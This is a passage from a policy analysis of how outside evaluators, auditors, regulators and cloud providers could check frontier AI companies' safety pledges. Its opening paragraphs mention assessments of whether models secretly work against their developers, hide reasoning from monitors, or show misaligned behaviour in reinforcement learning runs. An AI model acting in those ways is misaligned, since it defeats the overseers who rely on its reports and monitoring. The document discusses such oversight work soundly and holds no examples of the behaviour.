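Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment after training, according to ITPro's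 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The terms for Apollo are the most fully documented, and they differ from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment teams | Models, records and periods agreed for the four claims |
| Closed to the team | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
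| Publication | Its findings, after narrow redactions that it may dispute in public | Two reports, after redactions whose effect it may explain |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's researchers, the researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

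Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the logs. If it doesn't find them and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping rumours out of a technical report, but an employee with awkward information would probably notice that the first step is to involve their employer.

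In the NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company later fired. He called Altman's phrase about employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

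Goodfire, a different sort of assessor, studies the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator's independence is less certain when the company it evaluates might buy it.

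The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has tried to write rules for such cases. Its AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an assessor could be considering an offer from a company while judging its models. Donors to evaluators may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

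The Forum could close most of these gaps by redrafting the standard. Another of Bak-Coleman's objections is harder to address, because a standard that evaluators adopt for themselves can't stop them from worrying that a company won't invite them back.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's preferred name for AI. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but five other American signatories of those commitments, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord.

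The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. They monitor their models during training and deployment, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
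3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third layer is a firmer promise than the one made at Seoul, where companies agreed only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also explicitly names the role of intermediary, but the companies fill that role themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Trump fairly described the approach as "self-policing".

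In this arrangement, the auditor is the company's agent. The company chooses it, presumably pays it and can replace it, and the report goes to a committee of the company's board. This is delegation with the target as the principal, while the government's relationship with the company remains collaboration. A board committee has some reason to want an accurate report, because a disaster would harm the company. But in February Anthropic's board approved the weaker promise to pause, so a board isn't a reliable defence against a company changing its mind.

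Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assurance of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a giant loophole in the accord over who audits the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because a company could satisfy a loosely worded promise by choosing an undemanding auditor.

The accord has had some effect since October. OpenAI presented its four assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when announcing METR's access. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the accord but falls short of Altman's own pledge. He also says nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but according to ITPro, political pressure did. California had sued OpenAI that week over what it described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

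The government has not yet used the accord to check on anyone. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. It could recommend a common standard for auditors or name an auditor.

### Auditors that a law requires

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. The law requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models and must also assess the company's internal controls.

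The law addresses some of the usual weaknesses of private auditing. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before Pritzker signed it, says the auditor and developer can't have any financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the developer must hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

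A company can satisfy Seoul commitment VIII by saying that no outsiders checked whether it followed its safety framework. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an outside auditor check this. The auditor will see the unredacted framework and can compare it with what the company did.

The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year. It also still writes the framework, so an auditor might find that a company with very high thresholds had complied fully. The law firms describe the scope of the audits slightly differently. Skadden and WSGR emphasise compliance with the law's requirements, while Crowell & Moring write that the audits examine model risks and mitigations. If Crowell & Moring are right, an auditor could say more about whether the thresholds make sense.

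California's law on advanced AI has no equivalent requirement, but the state's legislators have proposed two ways of organising auditors. As introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Assembly Bill 1405, from the same session, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that publishes information about them and takes reports of misconduct. This would partly answer Desai's question, because the agency would keep a list of auditors.

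Congress may decide how much of this survives. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead make the federal law a minimum standard in these areas, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full revised text had not appeared.

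Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the prospects for state laws. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that Pritzker has asked Congress to build on what the states have done. The industry wants a single national standard. At a panel on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would restrict the states for three years. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Illinois's first audits are more than a year away, so Congress could replace the audit requirement before any auditor starts work.

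### The European code of practice

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as they would a summit pledge, but it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with a binding law, the AI Act. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

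The safety chapter of the code applies to the most capable models and covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments. A company writes a safety framework, assesses its model against it and reports the results. It gives the framework and the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office therefore receives details the company keeps from the public, a role the Seoul commitments gave to an unnamed "appointed body".

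Under the code, the company normally appoints independent external evaluators to examine the model. The company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives the company a reason not to search very hard.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including source code. The company doesn't choose these experts and can't dismiss them. This is ordinary delegation because the Commission grants the experts authority, receives their findings and decides whether to act. If a company breaks its own framework, the Commission can ask why, and the company can't safely leave the question unanswered, as Google first did with journalists.

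### Licensed private regulators

Two proposals explicitly apply the RIT model to AI, and both would give intermediaries more power than any of these arrangements does. The first is Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's proposal for regulatory markets. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one.

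Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures are slow and lack technical knowledge, while private regulators competing for customers would have an incentive to invent better ways of testing and supervising AI. The government would supervise a small number of regulators instead of every model, and could take away the licence of any regulator that became too lenient.

In RIT terms, the private regulator is an intermediary with a very broad role, because it both writes the detailed rules and enforces them. This is delegation, since the state grants authority on conditions and can revoke it. SB 813 has a similar design but is less coercive, since it would reward companies for using a certifier.

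One objection is that companies will shop for an easy regulator. Hadfield and Clark's answer works only if the government can measure outcomes. That would work reasonably well for driverless cars, because crashes are frequent enough to count. It's harder for a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon, because a regulator could do its job badly for years without an attack, so the absence of attacks would be weak evidence that it was doing its job well.

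### Cloud companies as a checkpoint

The second proposal is in *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Lennart Heim and colleagues. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Heim and colleagues want these compute providers to act as intermediaries in four ways:

- As **securers**, they protect models and data against theft.
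- As **record keepers**, they log who uses how much computing power.
- As **verifiers**, they confirm customers' identities and certain facts about what customers are doing.
- As **enforcers**, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

Other industries have precedents. Governments legally require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and banks to keep records and look for money laundering, because these companies already deal with the people concerned.

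A cloud company already has billing records and basic technical data about how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues think it could use these to tell whether a customer is training a large model, and to measure how much computing power the training uses, without reading the customer's code. It couldn't tell whether the customer had run a particular safety test. With further research, the customer might be able to prove such things without revealing anything else.

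These limits determine which Seoul promises a cloud provider could help to check. If a developer said it had stopped training a dangerous model, the provider might see that a very large training run was still going. It couldn't tell whether the developer had set a sensible threshold for biological risk, or whether the developer's safeguards kept the model below that threshold. So the provider could check for a pause quite well, but somebody else would first have to decide that a pause was due.

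The provider may also be a developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large clouds, signed the Seoul commitments, and have close partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recognise this and would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of computing power. Even so, Google would be reporting on itself, and in other cases on a competitor or a valuable partner.

The proposal's case study was Biden's executive order, under which the American government had begun to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Trump rescinded the order, which removed this basis for the proposal, but the technical argument doesn't depend on it.

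### Why authority is hard to take back

All these designs assume that a government can correct a mistake by withdrawing the intermediary's authority. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) describes how governments tried to do this, and largely failed, with credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade how likely companies, cities and countries are to repay their debts. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere had used the grades in their own rules, for instance to impose stricter requirements on institutions that held riskier investments. This made the agencies regulatory intermediaries and added to the authority they already had with investors.

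After the global financial crisis, many people blamed the agencies for unreliable ratings, and regulators tried to stop depending on them. According to Kruck, this was costly and complicated and hardly reduced the agencies' actual power. Investors still followed the ratings, and few good substitutes existed. Regulators mostly supervised the agencies more closely instead, which may have strengthened them further by treating them as a legitimate part of the system and suggesting that they only needed to improve.

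Kruck argues that an intermediary is harder to disempower if it started with considerable power of its own, regulators transferred a lot of authority to it, and they relied on it for a long time. These conditions reinforce one another. A regulator that can buy expertise stops building its own, so it becomes more dependent on the intermediary. People also get used to the arrangement, so the intermediary keeps its influence even after the formal rule has changed. This is how the trade-off between competence and control described in *The Governor's Dilemma* develops over time.

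He expects the problem to be worse in technical fields that change quickly, and AI is one. He also distinguishes how much a regulator needs an intermediary's resources from how easily it could get them elsewhere. In AI evaluation, the need is high and there are few alternatives. METR now works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI and has a contract with the European AI Office. It also helped to invent the safety frameworks that others are assessing. It might be the best organisation for each job, but having all these roles makes it difficult to do without.

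METR's position is still far from that of the rating agencies, because no law yet attaches consequences to its conclusions. The main danger today is that companies can dismiss METR too easily, which is the reverse of the danger Kruck describes. His warning applies more strongly to the proposals. A licensed private regulator would have considerable authority from its first day, and a certificate that protects a company in court would become valuable in itself. The large cloud companies would start with more power than almost any intermediary in history, and a government could hardly replace them.

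Kruck presents his study of a single case as an illustration of a theory that others should test, and he calls for comparisons between successful and failed attempts to take authority back. Rating agencies were also commercial firms with no particular concern for financial stability, while METR and Apollo care a lot about AI safety. That might make them better behaved, but regulators could become just as dependent on them as on rating agencies.

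### What law adds to independence

A government can write some independence into law, as Illinois has done. A developer there can't offer its auditor shares or a bonus for a good result, and it can't withhold a document from the auditor just because it is embarrassing. A voluntary evaluator can ask for such conditions but can't require them. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, for example, METR asked for private interviews with staff.

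A legal right of access also reduces the pressure that Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address. An evaluator inside Anthropic or OpenAI may worry about losing future access if it writes a harsh report. An auditor in Illinois may lose next year's contract, but its successor will have the same right to see the company's materials. The Commission's experts face even less pressure because the company has no say in appointing them.

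This is compatible with Kruck's argument, since a law that protects an intermediary may also entrench it. But a legislature can make an intermediary independent without giving it much authority. The Illinois auditor gets extensive rights to information, yet it reports on compliance and does not decide whether a company may release a model. If auditors generally did poor work, the state could change the requirement without having to replace a licensing body. A certifier under SB 813 or a licensed regulator would be harder to remove because companies would rely on its approval for their legal position.

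Kruck's argument implies that governments should also keep some expertise of their own. The British AI Security Institute and the AI Office are useful for this reason even if they never publish a verdict on a pledge, because a government with its own testers can tell when a private evaluator is wrong and can credibly threaten to replace it.

### Reaching companies abroad

The main advantage of the Seoul pledge is that one text covers companies from seven jurisdictions, if the European Union is counted as well as France. Nine of the twenty signatories are based outside the United States, three of them in China, and the White House accord covers none of the nine. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI examine only the companies that invited them, and the Illinois law in practice applies mainly to large American developers. CBS News reports that the law's threshold is $500 million in annual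 revenue, which several of the smaller Seoul signatories probably don't earn.

The Hiroshima framework has the widest possible reach because any organisation can report from anywhere, but for the same reason it has the weakest hold on companies. The EU's AI Act has more force abroad because it applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A Chinese or Emirati developer must comply if it wants European customers. A company can avoid the Act by staying out of the European market, and the Act does not stop a model that its developer uses only at home.

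Cloud companies could reach foreign developers who rent chips from them. Heim and colleagues stress that many countries would have to adopt the scheme, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Alibaba and Tencent run large clouds in China, so Chinese signatories could find intermediaries at home.

The table compares the intermediaries by the control that each party has over them. Entries for the two proposals describe what their designers intend.

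| Intermediary | Who selects it | Who pays | What it may see | To whom it reports | Who can dismiss it | Orchestration or delegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, for Hiroshima reports | G7 governments | Its member governments | What companies write about themselves | The public | The G7 could endorse another body | Close to orchestration |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Donors, in METR's case | From agreed records to nearly all that a risk team sees | Usually the public, after redactions | The company | Resembles orchestration, with the target as orchestrator |
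| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | The company's controls and monitoring | A committee of the company's board | The company | Delegation by the target |
| Auditor in Illinois, from 2028 | The company | The company, whatever the result | All materials reasonably necessary | The company, which publishes a summary | The company | Delegation by the target, within legal limits |
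| Evaluator under the EU code | The company | Normally the company | What it needs to test the model | The company, which reports to the AI Office | The company | Delegation by the target, under a regulator's supervision |
| Expert appointed under the EU's AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The model, including source code if necessary | The Commission | The Commission | Delegation |
| Licensed private regulator (proposal) | The company, from a licensed list | The company | What its licence requires companies to show | The government | The government, by revoking the licence; the company, by switching | Delegation |
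| Compute provider (proposal) | The law names the role; the developer picks the provider | The developer, as a customer | Customer identity, type of work, computing power used | The government | The government could lift the duty but hardly replace the provider | Close to delegation, by legal command |
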